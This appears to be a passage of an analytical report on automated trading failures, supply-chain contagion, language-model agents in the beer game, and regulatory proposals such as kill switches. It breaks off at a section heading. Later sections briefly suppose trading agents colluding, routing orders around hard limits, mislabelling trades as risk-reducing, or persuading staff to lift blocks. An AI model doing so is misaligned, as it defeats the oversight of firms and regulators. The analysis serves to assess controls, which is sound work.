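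A shortage of capacity and a quarterly review of what its houses would sell for led Zillow to stop buying. On 18 October, it announced that it would sign no new contracts to buy homes that year, blaming a backlog of renovations. On 2 November, after the review, Zillow (2021) wrote down the value of its houses by about $304 million because it had paid more than it now expected to get back. It also said it would close the program and cut about a quarter of its workforce. The review therefore revealed the overpayment between one and four months after the purchases.

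The full-year write-down was $407.9 million and the company's net loss was $527.8 million, according to Zillow's annual report (*Form 10-K*). Like a kill switch, the October announcement stopped only new orders. Zillow still had to complete the purchases it had already agreed to, and closed the last by 31 January 2022.

Zillow's chief executive said that house prices had proved much harder to forecast than the company expected. Shareholders who sued Zillow blame its managers' decisions instead. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington summarised their allegations in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2024) but had not yet tested them. The shareholders claim that managers raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7 percent, or $28,000 on a $400,000 house, to catch up with competitors, and that purchases more than doubled in a quarter. They also claim that Zillow cut what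 it paid contractors, and that the backlog formed because many contractors then turned down work.

If the shareholders are right, human approval increased the losses, because people overrode a more accurate price. Zillow was still contesting the case in August 2026, when Real Estate News (2026) reported that the company had petitioned the Supreme Court.

The losses built up slowly, which did much to contain the damage. The third-quarter write-down averages about $3.3 million a day, and Knight Capital lost that much every 20 seconds during its 2012 trading failure. Zillow also had the money to absorb the loss. It ended 2021 with $3.4 billion in cash and investments and was meeting the conditions on its loans. Many employees lost their jobs when the program closed, but the closure did not threaten the company or its lenders.

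### How one supplier's failure reaches others

A company that runs out of parts can harm its customers even if its own finances are sound. To measure that harm, economists need failures that the customers did not cause, such as those that follow natural disasters.

In a 2016 study, the economists Jean-Noël Barrot and Julien Sauvagnat compared large US companies whose suppliers had been hit by disasters with companies whose suppliers had not. Sales growth at the affected companies dropped by 2 to 3 percentage points, and the losses were concentrated where the supplier made a specialised input that was hard to replace. When these companies cut production, their other suppliers, which no disaster had hit, also lost sales. This is good evidence that a second supplier helps, but only if it can make the same part.

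In a 2021 paper, Vasco Carvalho and colleagues used a credit agency's records of which Japanese firms bought from which to study the effects of the 2011 earthquake. Sales growth fell by between 3 and 4 percentage points at firms with a supplier in the disaster area, and firms that sold to the area also lost business. The damage reached customers of customers and suppliers of suppliers, weakening with each step. The worst-hit region produced less than 5 percent of Japan's output, but the researchers estimated, using an economic model, that the disaster reduced the country's growth by 0.47 percentage points over the following year.

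The Japanese losses were widespread but mostly modest for each firm, which suggests that spare stock and alternative suppliers absorbed part of the shock. They may not always do so. In a 2022 model by Matthew Elliott, Benjamin Golub and Matthew Leduc, a network can cope with many separate failures and still collapse when all its links become slightly less reliable.

Suppose every firm needs two inputs and has two possible suppliers for each. A link to a supplier works with probability *x*, and the supplier can itself produce with probability *r*. Each supplier therefore delivers with probability *xr*, and both suppliers of an input fail with probability (1 − *xr*)². The firm can produce only if it gets both inputs. In a very long chain, where every stage is equally reliable:

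*r* = [1 − (1 − *xr*)²]²

| Chance that each link works | Share of firms that can produce |
|---|---|
| 90 percent | 97 percent |
| 85 percent | 86 percent |
| 84 percent | None |

When links go from working 85 percent of the time to 84 percent, the failures at each stage cause more failures at the next, and nothing stops them. The share of firms that can produce drops less suddenly in a shorter chain. With ten stages and links that work 80 percent of the time, about 42 percent of firms could still produce.

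Elliott and his colleagues also found that firms' own decisions may bring them close to collapse. A more reliable link benefits a firm's customers and their customers, but the firm alone pays for it, so it spends too little on reliability. This result is theoretical and doesn't measure how close any real industry is to collapse, but it supports the critics' point that a system can become fragile even when each firm's decision is reasonable.

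### Two suppliers with one component

Having two suppliers gives much less protection if both depend on the same thing. The security company CrowdStrike showed this on 19 July 2024, when it sent a faulty update to customers' Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then many machines had crashed and could not restart normally. The update affected computers at airlines, hospitals and banks, and Microsoft estimated the total at 8.5 million, fewer than 1 percent of all Windows computers. Staff had to repair many of them by hand, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over several days.

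If a hospital bought supplies from two distributors that both ran CrowdStrike's software, both could have stopped taking orders on the same morning. Suppose each distributor has a 5 percent chance of failing in a given month. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.25 percent. If 1 percentage point of each distributor's 5 percent comes from a shared component that stops both, the chance that both fail is about 1.2 percent, nearly five times as high.

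The same arithmetic makes trading agents dangerous when they act together. In a supply chain, the common cause may be harder to see, because a buyer usually doesn't know which security software its suppliers run or which AI model places their orders.

CrowdStrike fits the critics' argument better than Cisco or Zillow does, because one firm's mistake seriously disrupted many others. Quickly withdrawing the update protected only the computers that had not yet received it. The company later began releasing such updates in stages, so that a fault would appear on a small group of machines first. This is a real improvement, but it depends on each software supplier doing the same.

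### Language models in the beer game

Researchers have started to test how AI agents order stock using the beer game, a classroom exercise about the bullwhip effect. Its four players form a supply chain of retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each player decides every week how much to order, trying to avoid both surplus stock and shortages. In the standard version, described in *Behaviorally Grounded Model-Based and Model Free Cost Reduction* (2022), customers' orders rise once, from 4 units to 8. Only the retailer sees this increase, and deliveries take time, so players often order again before their earlier orders arrive.

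In 2025 a team from Harvard, MIT and Georgia Tech reported in *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous* that agents running on newer models had overcome the bullwhip effect. In a longer paper, *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, the team (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) showed how uneven the results were. They had language models play all four roles for 25 weeks and repeated each game 30 times with the same customer orders.

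| Model | Average cost | Cost of the worst game | Standard deviation, as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B after extra training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

On average, GPT-5 mini's costs were 33 percent lower than student teams' costs, and Qwen's were 77 percent lower. But GPT-5 mini's worst game cost more than twice its average. A company that tried the agent for a few months could easily see only good results.

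The models' own inconsistency caused much of the trouble. Even when the researchers kept customers' orders at 4 units throughout, the agents' orders varied from game to game. The differences were small at the retailer and larger at the distributor and the factory. They also grew over time, because one odd order changes the stock that later decisions depend on.

A simple limit on each agent's total spending, set at twice the total customer demand, stopped agents from placing huge orders after they ran out of stock. Average costs fell by 25 percent for GPT-5 mini and 41 percent for Llama. The paper gives both 3 and 22 percent for Qwen, so its average saving is unclear. The limit had a larger effect on bad outcomes, cutting the cost of Qwen's worst game by 45 percent.

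Redundancy did not help when all the answers came from the same model. Long and colleagues asked the model for 10 or 100 answers to each ordering decision and used the most common one. The orders remained just as unstable because the answers tended to contain the same mistakes, such as leaving out beer already on its way.

Extra training made the agents much steadier, but only when one model learned from the experience of all four roles. Training a separate model for each role on that role's own costs made the chain perform worse than it did with no extra training. Real suppliers are usually separate companies that do not share their costs, so they are more likely to train their agents separately.

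Instructions could also make agents order too much. In *LLMs for Supply Chain Management* (2025), researchers told some agents to avoid shortages at all costs and to place larger orders early. A manager might reasonably give such instructions after a bad year. In the worked example above, a business that aims for more stock passes a larger swing on to its supplier.

These experiments are much simpler than a real supply chain. There is one product, nobody can switch suppliers, and no company goes bankrupt. Unlike the agents that ran simulated shops, the players can't deceive each other, so the results concern honest mistakes. Newer models have since been released and may be steadier.

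The researchers set the spending limit knowing how much customers would buy, but a company has to base its limit on a forecast. If Cisco had capped its purchases at twice the demand it expected in 2000, the cap would have been highest when the forecast was most wrong.

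## Surveys, inspections and official proposals

The accident reports describe firms whose checks failed. Regulators learn about ordinary firms through inspections and surveys. The results suggest that trading firms generally have the basic checks and that few let AI agents trade freely. The results give much less evidence of how the checks would perform in an emergency, because regulators mostly read documents and asked questions.

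### What inspectors found

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covers ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money. The regulator read each firm's assessment of its own compliance with RTS 6, the rules on trading algorithms. It then asked for data and met the firms to discuss particular areas.

All ten firms had adequate pre-trade controls. Many ran them on an internal server, so an order that broke a limit could not leave the firm.

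The weaknesses were mostly in how people managed the controls. Some firms had not clearly decided who was responsible for the limits, and some compliance staff did not understand how they worked. At some firms, a few employees had to handle many alerts about possible market abuse. Firms that bought their algorithms relied on the supplier's simulations of how the algorithms would behave under stress. Similar weaknesses undermined Citigroup's limits and alerts in 2022.

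Ten firms are also a small sample. If a quarter of all such firms had inadequate controls, a random sample of ten would still include none of them about 6 percent of the time. The FCA did not explain how it chose the firms, and it described most weaknesses as affecting "some" of them, so outsiders can't tell how many had each problem. As the firms' supervisor, it has an interest in showing that its supervision works, although it did publish the weaknesses. It asked two firms for formal assurances of progress and had made no further data requests by September 2025, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request.

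In January 2024, ESMA and national regulators began a joint examination of pre-trade controls in the EU. ESMA's 2026 briefing explains what firms should do, so it is weaker evidence of their actual practice.

The FCA has since looked at AI systems more broadly. Some firms set up oversight only after deploying a system, or did not adapt their monitoring as the system changed, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). The regulator also confirmed that firms will have to report significant AI failures and near misses, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026).

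Near-miss reports could fill a large gap in the evidence. Suppose trading programs malfunction 200 times in a year and pre-trade limits stop 190 of those malfunctions before they do any damage. The limits worked 95 percent of the time, but the public record contains only some of the ten failures. If firms also had to report the 190 near misses, regulators could estimate the success rate.

### How many firms let AI agents trade

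The most detailed figures on adoption come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey it conducted with the FCA. The survey had 196 respondents, but most of the detailed findings come from the 105 that completed the full questionnaire. Of these, 80 percent had deployed AI agents, mostly to advise people who then made and carried out the decision.

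Far fewer firms gave agents much freedom. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that 46 percent had agents that could act within defined restrictions, 22 percent had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2 percent, or about two of the 105 firms, had agents with broad autonomy. Even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10 percent expected agents to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026).

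Other surveys give very different figures, partly because they count different things. Phoebe Seers of Reuters cited a Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey that found 52 percent "using" agentic AI. The law firm Burges Salmon, in *An eye on AI in financial services*, describes what appears to be the same result as more than half of firms "experimenting" with agents, with about 21 percent past the pilot stage. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance reported that 62 percent of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93 percent of those gave the agents autonomy, according to CIO Dive. Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission surveyed 20 large institutions that summer, according to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！證監調查*.

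| Survey | Who answered | What it counted | Share of firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England and FCA | 105 UK firms | Agents with broad autonomy | 2% |
| Bank of England and FCA | The same firms | Agents that act within defined restrictions | 46% |
| Hong Kong regulator | 20 large institutions | Agentic AI in business operations | 30%, and another 25% running pilots |
| Cambridge centre | Financial firms in many countries | Using or experimenting with agentic AI | 52% |
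| Cloud Security Alliance | Financial firms | Agents with some autonomy | About 58% |

Much of the gap between 2 and 58 percent may come from different uses of the word "autonomy". An agent that can reset a customer's password without approval has some autonomy but can't move a market. The publishers and respondents also have different interests. The Cloud Security Alliance gains if firms worry about agents, because it promotes cloud security and its members include companies that sell it. The British and Hong Kong firms were reporting on themselves to their regulators, which gave them a reason to sound cautious.

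JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026), a Risk.net article, reports that professional traders think agents that could replace them are far off because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. These traders know the work well, but their own jobs are at stake, which may bias their forecast.

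Private investors may adopt agents faster, as Robinhood's 150,000 or more agent accounts suggest. In research for the FCA, a fifth of UK adults, equivalent to 11 million people, said they were likely to use AI that acts on their finances within goals they set. The figure measures intentions and covers much more than trading. But if private investors adopt agents first, the broker will often be the only professional checking those agents.

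The British survey also found that firms depend heavily on the same suppliers. Outside companies provided 53 percent of the AI systems that firms considered most important. Three companies accounted for 54 percent of firms' relationships with AI model suppliers, and three for 79 percent of those with cloud providers. Only 24 percent of firms claimed a deep understanding of the systems they bought, and 81 percent relied mainly on the supplier's assurances. These figures count relationships, so they don't show how many trades depend on one model, but they help show how one faulty update could affect many firms, even if each has good limits.

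### Whether people can check what agents do

Sarah Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, a speech at a European Central Bank forum on 30 June, said that relying on a person to approve every action by an autonomous agent was "unlikely to be realistic". She added that regulators had not designed their existing rules with such agents in mind. Hong Kong's regulator similarly wants controls to match an application's authority and potential impact, without requiring a person to approve every output or action.

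The arithmetic supports them. The US stock market is open for six and a half hours, or 23,400 seconds. Suppose 150,000 agent accounts each place one order a day and reviewers work without a break:

| Time spent on each order | Orders one reviewer can check in a day | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 2,340 | About 64 |
| 30 seconds | 780 | About 190 |
| 2 minutes | 195 | About 770 |
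| 10 minutes | 39 | About 3,850 |

A reviewer can notice an absurd order quantity in ten seconds, but a pre-trade limit can catch it faster. Checking whether a news report is true could easily take ten minutes. Professional trading programs send far more orders than a person could review. In 2013, Everbright's program sent 26,082 orders in two seconds, which would have taken one reviewer 217 hours to check at 30 seconds each.

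Besides the problem of speed, people are poor at catching the errors of a machine that is usually right. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task. Some had a computer aid that announced important events. When the aid failed to announce an event, those students responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students who had the same instruments but no aid.

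Experience only partly protects people from wrong automated advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong rather than right, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 percent among the most experienced radiologists and from 80 to 20 percent among the least experienced.

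People also miss more errors when errors are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in 100 did.

None of these experiments involved traders, so they give only a rough idea of how well a reviewer would do. Suppose one order in 1,000 is harmful, and reviewers miss 30 percent of the harmful orders and reject 1 percent of the harmless ones. Of 150,000 orders a day, they would stop 105 harmful orders, let 45 through and reject about 1,500 harmless ones. A reviewer under pressure to keep customers happy might soon start approving nearly everything.

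Human review becomes more practical if people see only unusual orders. If software passed 1 percent of the 150,000 orders to eight reviewers, they could spend two minutes on each. But the software would have to choose the right orders. It would probably flag an order for 40 times the usual quantity and miss a small sale prompted by a false headline, or slightly smaller purchases by programs that have learned to collude.

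Approval can also slow a crash even when reviewers reject nothing. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, 400 agents sold within about four minutes of a false headline. If one reviewer had spent 30 seconds on each order, the last would have waited more than three hours. The market would have had time to recover, but customers with a good reason to sell would have been angry. The delay comes from the queue, so it would largely disappear if each agent's owner approved its sales on a phone.

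### How the Bank of England's position changed

The Bank of England has moved from monitoring the risk of AI trading to asking whether it needs new controls. In a May 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep?*, Jonathan Hall of its Financial Policy Committee warned that semi-autonomous trading agents could collude without detection or worsen volatility, and that heads of trading would be responsible if anything went wrong, according to Global Trading's piece of the same name. In October 2025 he told MPs that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time, Les Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

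In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the Bank and the FCA for what it called a "wait-and-see approach". The Bank rejected the criticism in an April letter and cited its scenario analysis and simulations, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

Breeden then raised the possibility of controls similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Computer Weekly's article is headlined *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*, but Breeden presented the idea as a question that work such as Project Logos, the central banks' simulation of AI fund managers, could explore. She listed two others: whether markets that use agents are resilient enough, and whether developers could build public policy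 aims into the agents' goals.

In November 2026 Hall repeated his warnings and added that agents could threaten the supply of buyers and sellers, as Jakubowski reported. Later that month the Financial Policy Committee judged that agents still had only a limited role in functions important to the whole financial system. It wanted safeguards to develop as firms gave agents more authority. It also accepted one of the critics' main points, that many agents could together cause problems even if each worked as intended.

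### Proposals for failures that span firms

Besides Breeden's idea, three sets of proposals deal with agents at many firms. On 10 June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators from major economies, began a consultation on responsible use of AI. Its 12 proposed practices cover management oversight, model governance, testing and incident handling.

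*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, considers the possibility that AI as capable as people at most tasks will first emerge from many limited agents working together. It proposes controlled markets for such agents, with halts that take effect in stages. DeepMind develops AI agents, so it has an interest in solutions that let agents keep trading.

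The economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann argue in *AI Financial Crises* (2024) that crises which once took days or weeks to develop could take minutes or hours. They have suggested that central banks connect their own AI systems to those of financial firms, and that emergency support start automatically once markets reach a set level of stress.

| Proposal | What would trigger it | Who could see the data | Who has authority across borders | What harm it could do |
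|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market-wide kill switch | Not yet decided | Each country's regulators and exchanges, in part | Nobody | It could remove buyers as well as sellers |
| FSB practices | A firm's own tests and incidents | Mainly the firm | National regulators, if they adopt the practices | Firms could end up with similar controls that fail together |
| Halts in stages | Successive warning levels | Whoever runs the agents' market | The operator, within that market only | Agents could move their trading elsewhere |
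| Automatic central bank support | A preset level of stress | The central bank, through links to firms | Each central bank, mainly in its own currency | Firms could take more risk because they expect a rescue |

#### Choosing the trigger

A price fall is the easiest trigger to measure, but it doesn't show whether a faulty model or bad news was the cause. Regulators could also look for agents acting alike. Suppose 1,000 independent agents are each equally likely to buy or sell. The share selling would almost always be between 45 and 55 percent, so if 60 percent were selling, something probably influenced many of them at once. That influence could be a true report that a company had lost its largest customer, so the trigger would detect herding without showing whether the herd was wrong. Neither trigger would catch the collusion that worries Hall.

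Even an accurate trigger would cause more false halts than real ones if AI meltdowns are rare. Suppose a meltdown happens once every ten years, and the trigger always catches it but also goes off by mistake on one ordinary day in 1,000. Ten years have about 2,500 trading days, so there would be two or three false halts for every real one. Halting in stages would make these mistakes less disruptive. A first warning might only limit the size of agents' orders, and a regulator would stop trading only if the problem grew.

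#### Seeing the trouble in time

Much of the data regulators collect arrives too late to help in a crisis that lasts minutes. UK and EU firms have until the end of the next working day to report completed trades. The FCA receives about a billion rows of data a day and is building an AI agent to help supervise some 9,000 small firms, according to the National Law Review's *Agentic AI* (2026). The agent could find market abuse sooner, but it can't act on trades until firms report them.

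Exchanges immediately see the orders placed with them, but not those placed elsewhere. European rules also require records that identify the algorithm behind an order, though the identifying code doesn't show which language model the algorithm uses. To stop every agent running on a faulty model, an exchange would need an up-to-date register linking algorithms to models, and firms would have to report any change of model before trading with the new one.

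The direct links that Danielsson and Uthemann suggest could be much faster. Firms might resist them because their positions and strategies are valuable secrets, and an attacker who got into the system would learn a lot about the whole market.

#### Finding someone with authority

US law already lets the SEC suspend trading in nearly all securities for up to 90 days unless the president objects. But this power does not cover government bonds, currencies or exchanges abroad, where the same agents could keep trading. A halt that covered only some markets may have worsened the 2016 sterling crash.

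The FSB can recommend common rules but can't order a trading halt. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, has called for more international cooperation, especially with China, on testing AI models before and after release. Such tests might prevent some failures, but they would not determine who stops trading when one occurs. The chief executive of Britain's FCA told MPs in October 2026 that he was not yet asking for new powers over AI.

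A company that supplies a model could often act faster than any regulator by cutting off access worldwide. But it would not know its customers' positions, and the cutoff might disable software they were using to manage the crisis.

#### What a halt could break

Stopping every AI agent would help only if the agents were selling more than they were buying. Suppose 1,000 sell orders and 800 buy orders arrive each second, so the price is falling. If agents place 600 of the sell orders and 300 of the buy orders, stopping them leaves 400 sell orders and 500 buy orders, and the fall should end. If those agent figures are reversed, 700 sell orders and only 200 buy orders remain, and the fall gets worse. In the 2010 flash crash, many firms' own systems paused at once and removed buyers in this way.

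A kill switch could also interrupt a firm between two linked trades. A dealer's agent might have bought $50 million of shares from a customer and be about to sell futures to offset the risk. Blocking that sale would leave the dealer with an unintended bet on the shares. Letting agents complete trades that reduce their firm's risk would avoid this, but an exchange can't see the firm's whole position, and an agent trained to make a profit might learn to describe any trade as reducing risk.

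Automatic central bank support avoids these problems because it adds buyers or cash without stopping anyone. It might also prevent some runs, since an agent that expects the central bank to step in after a 10 percent fall has less reason to sell for fear of a 20 percent one. But it would transfer some of the losses to the public, and a firm that knew the trigger could borrow more, expecting the central bank to limit its losses.

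## Do contained failures show strong checks or simple algorithms?

Most of the automated failures described so far stayed contained, at least for the wider market. Defenders credit the checks, while critics reply that the programs were too simple to do worse. Both explanations fit the past, but they have different implications for AI agents. If the checks contained the failures, they should also contain failures by AI agents, because they restrict orders and money regardless of what kind of program is trading. But if the failures stayed contained because the programs were simple, the record is not evidence that the checks would stop a program that can plan around them.

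### What each explanation leads us to expect

If checks are what contain failures, a failure should end when a check takes effect, such as when a pre-trade limit blocks the next order, a halt stops trading, or reconciliation exposes an unwanted position. Firms with better checks should also lose less from the same error.

If failures stay contained because the programs are limited, a failure should end when the program runs out of orders or money, when someone switches it off, or when other traders buy what it has sold too cheaply. Better checks should then make little difference.

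| What ended it | Episode | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| An automatic check | Flash crash, 2010 | Buyers also had to return, and the fund's program kept selling until it had sold its full amount |
| A later check by an institution | Goldman Sachs, 2013 | The orders had already traded when exchanges cancelled or repriced many of them |
| A later check by an institution | Cisco, 2001 | Managers had chosen to build up stock, so software was at most partly to blame |
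| A later check by an institution | Zillow, 2021 | A backlog of renovations had already stopped new purchases |
| A person | Knight, 2012 | Staff first made the fault worse |
| A person | Everbright, 2013 | The program had sent its orders within two seconds, and most of them lapsed |
| A person | Citigroup, 2022 | Automatic controls had already stopped most of the order |
| Automatic selling ran out | Sterling, 2016 | This is probable, not certain |
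| Automatic selling ran out | Crypto, 2025 | This is also only probable, and exchanges forcibly closed some winning positions |
| Unclear | US shares, October 1987 | The US had no market-wide halt |
| Unclear | US shares, August 2015 | Exchanges paused trading 1,278 times, which may have prolonged the trouble |

An automatic check ended one of these 11 episodes, and slower institutional checks ended three more. Even the 2010 pause depended on other buyers arriving in the time it gave them. Mother Jones (2010) quotes the official finding that, as prices fell, long-term sellers sold more than 80,000 futures contracts while long-term buyers bought only about 50,000. The human evasions also ended in different ways. A capital calculation exposed Kerviel, Archegos ran out of money, and police arrested Sarao.

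The cases in which a person stopped the program fit both explanations. A kill switch is a check, and so is the risk screen that alerted Citigroup's trader. But switching a program off is easy only if the program does nothing to prevent it. Knight's staff needed 45 minutes to stop their router, even though it was not hiding its trades or avoiding their repairs.

It is hard to divide the credit between checks and algorithms even when we know what every control did. Citigroup's systems blocked, refused or suspended about $418 billion of its $444 billion basket, but the trader had also chosen a program that spreads sales over the day. Suppose the program had sold the $189 billion it accepted at an even pace until European markets closed, about seven and a half hours later. By the time the trader cancelled, after 14 minutes, it would have sold about $6 billion, compared with the actual $1.4 billion.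 On that rough estimate, suspending $163 billion of orders prevented less than $5 billion of sales before the cancellation. The suspensions would have mattered far more if nobody had noticed the error until the afternoon.

### Why 20 contained failures barely change the odds

Thomas (2024) states in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that an observation should move us towards each hypothesis in proportion to how likely that hypothesis made the observation. If two hypotheses made it almost equally likely, it gives us little reason to prefer one over the other.

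Suppose the two explanations are equally likely at first, and we then learn that 20 failures of simple programs were all contained. If strong checks would contain 99 percent of such failures, the chance of containing all 20 is 0.99²⁰, or 82 percent. If the programs' own limits would contain 98 percent, the chance is 0.98²⁰, or 67 percent. The probability of the strong-checks explanation therefore rises from 50 percent to only 82/(82 + 67), or 55 percent.

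The result depends on how often a simple program's failure would have stayed bounded without effective checks:

| Failures that would stay bounded without effective checks | Chance that all 20 would | Probability of strong checks afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 98 percent | 67 percent | 55 percent |
| 90 percent | 12 percent | 87 percent |
| 70 percent | 0.08 percent | 99.9 percent |

Defenders and critics of the checks disagree about what would have happened without them, and counting contained failures can't resolve that disagreement. A defender who thinks that simple programs were very dangerous can therefore reasonably find the record convincing, and a critic who thinks they were nearly harmless can reasonably ignore it.

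Some cases support the critics' high figure. No automatic control stopped Knight's program, yet the wider market kept working. Prices also recovered after several sudden moves in markets that had no trading halt. But brokers, banks and clearing houses still had capital and margin in these cases, so none of them shows what happens without any checks.

### How much risk a clean record allows

Now set aside the cause of containment and ask how often a failure might become a catastrophe, meaning one that brings down several major institutions. Take 20 as a round number for the well-documented failures, none of which did. If each failure had a chance *p* of becoming a catastrophe, the chance of seeing none in 20 would be (1 − *p*)²⁰. To find the highest rate that the record allows at 95 percent confidence, we set this equal to 5 percent:

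*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

Even if 14 percent of serious failures became catastrophes, a clean record like this one would still occur about one time in 20. With one serious failure a year, that rate would mean a catastrophe about every seven years.

A common shortcut, the "rule of three", divides 3 by the number of observations, which gives an upper limit of 15 percent here. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, say the shortcut needs at least 30 observations, so the exact formula is better for 20. They also warn against treating the upper limit as the likely rate. Their formula for a best estimate, 2/(5*n*), gives 2 percent for 20 observations, or one catastrophe in 50 failures.

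*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that deliberately cautious upper limits can mislead people who use them in later decisions. It recommends combining the observations with everything else we know. For ordinary trading programs, that includes how much capital banks hold and how quickly buyers usually return, which may justify a figure well below 14 percent. We know much less about AI agents, so the figure for them would depend heavily on what each person already believed.

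The calculation also assumes the failures were independent, which favors the defenders. The failures at Knight, Everbright and Goldman occurred within 13 months of one another, and many of the other firms traded under similar rules. If the 20 failures provide only as much information as ten independent ones, the upper limit rises to 26 percent.

Even a much longer record of contained failures would apply only to systems like those observed. By the formula in *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026), ruling out a catastrophe rate above 1 percent takes 299 failures without a catastrophe. But if those failures all came from programs that repeat an error, they would set no upper limit on the rate for agents that look for ways around a check.

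### Which failures are missing from the record

Errors that a check stops early rarely reach the public record, which makes the checks look weaker than they are. The table of endings credits few to automatic checks, which is poor evidence that those checks are weak. Even if they stopped nearly every fault before it did visible damage, the few that reached the newspapers would be those that something else had ended.

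Other gaps make the checks look stronger than they are. A small trading firm ruined by its own software may close without any public inquiry, and a study of only surviving firms would miss it. In one of Thomas's examples, a researcher makes the same mistake by seeking out ten centenarians and finding that none has had a fatal heart attack. The researcher can learn almost nothing about their diet from this, because anyone who had died of a heart attack could not have been in the group. A better study of trading firms would start with a list of those operating in 2010 and find out what happened to each.

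The problem could be worse for a catastrophe large enough to kill the people who keep records. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) claimed that we systematically underestimate how often such events happen, because nobody survives to count them. Thomas disagrees and argues that our long survival is evidence that they are rare. This dispute hardly matters for markets, since even a complete financial collapse would leave plenty of people to write about it.

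Undetected harm is a more serious gap. In another of Thomas's examples, a woman fishes with a net that has six-inch holes, so catching only big fish gives her little or no evidence about how many small ones are in the pond. Similarly, investigators mostly notice sudden price moves and large losses. They would easily miss programs that had learned to collude, or a spoofer who moved prices less than Sarao did.

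Regulators could measure how much spoofing they miss by secretly adding known cases to a copy of their trading data and checking how many their staff find. A low count of real cases would be reassuring if staff found 95 percent of the added ones, but not if they found only 20 percent.

We can't assume that these biases cancel out. Most of the missing cases are probably errors that checks blocked early, because firms make small mistakes constantly. But a few undetected or forgotten failures could matter more than thousands of rejected typing errors, since they show where the checks don't work.

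### Whether hard limits would bind a capable agent

The defenders' best reply is that a hard limit outside a program's control constrains a highly capable agent as much as a faulty one. The FCA made a similar point about people in the Citigroup case, noting that a hard limit on a basket's total value also reduces the risk that someone will deliberately misuse the order system to commit a crime. Wang and Saxena's simulated crashes also support this reply. Automatic freezes and hard loss limits outside the language model removed the agents' effect on prices in all 15 variations they tested.

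Critics can still point out that a limit can stop only the orders it checks. Citigroup already had a hard block on orders larger than 95 percent of a share's average daily trading, but it applied only to orders sent directly to the market, and the mistaken basket went through the firm's trading algorithms. According to the FCA, the same block on that route would have cancelled every order in the basket. The London trader took the unprotected route by accident, but an agent could learn to prefer it because more of its orders got through that way.

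Staff can also remove limits that a program can't remove itself. The Star reports that the Goldman employee who lifted the firm's blocks in 2013 believed he had the authority to do so, and that nobody objected. No program had tried to persuade him, but an agent that can write messages to staff could give them a plausible reason to lift a block. A firm that wants its limits to stay in place would therefore have to restrict who can change them.

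Some firms may not have the controls at all. Wang and Saxena cite a survey by the information company Wolters Kluwer in which 72 percent of US banks lacked kill switches or failure-reporting procedures for AI models. The figure covers all uses of AI at banks, and a bank without a kill switch for a model may still be able to cancel the model's orders.

### Whether checks will improve in time

Defenders also argue that today's checks are stronger than those in place during past failures, because each failure leads to repairs. The SEC approved trading halts for single stocks within two months of the 2010 flash crash, as CNNMoney (2010) reported. Within 11 days of its error, Citigroup had added the missing limit on basket value, extended the 95 percent block to its algorithms, and tightened the control that suspends orders after a large price move.

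But repairs don't always go far enough. The SEC found that after its test-data error in October 2011, Knight restricted the system involved to market hours, made it stop quoting after a trade, and added an item to a checklist. None of these repairs could have stopped a different fault that nearly destroyed the firm ten months later.

Learning from failures also requires surviving them. Suppose regulators need ten serious failures to discover and repair the gaps that AI agents expose. The chance of getting through all ten without a catastrophe is 82 percent if each failure has a 2 percent chance of becoming one, but only 22 percent if each has a 14 percent chance. The record of 20 failures is compatible with both rates, so it can't show that relying on accidental failures to find the gaps is safe. Tests on simulated markets and copies of real order systems would let firms find some of the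 gaps without taking that risk.

### What evidence would separate the explanations

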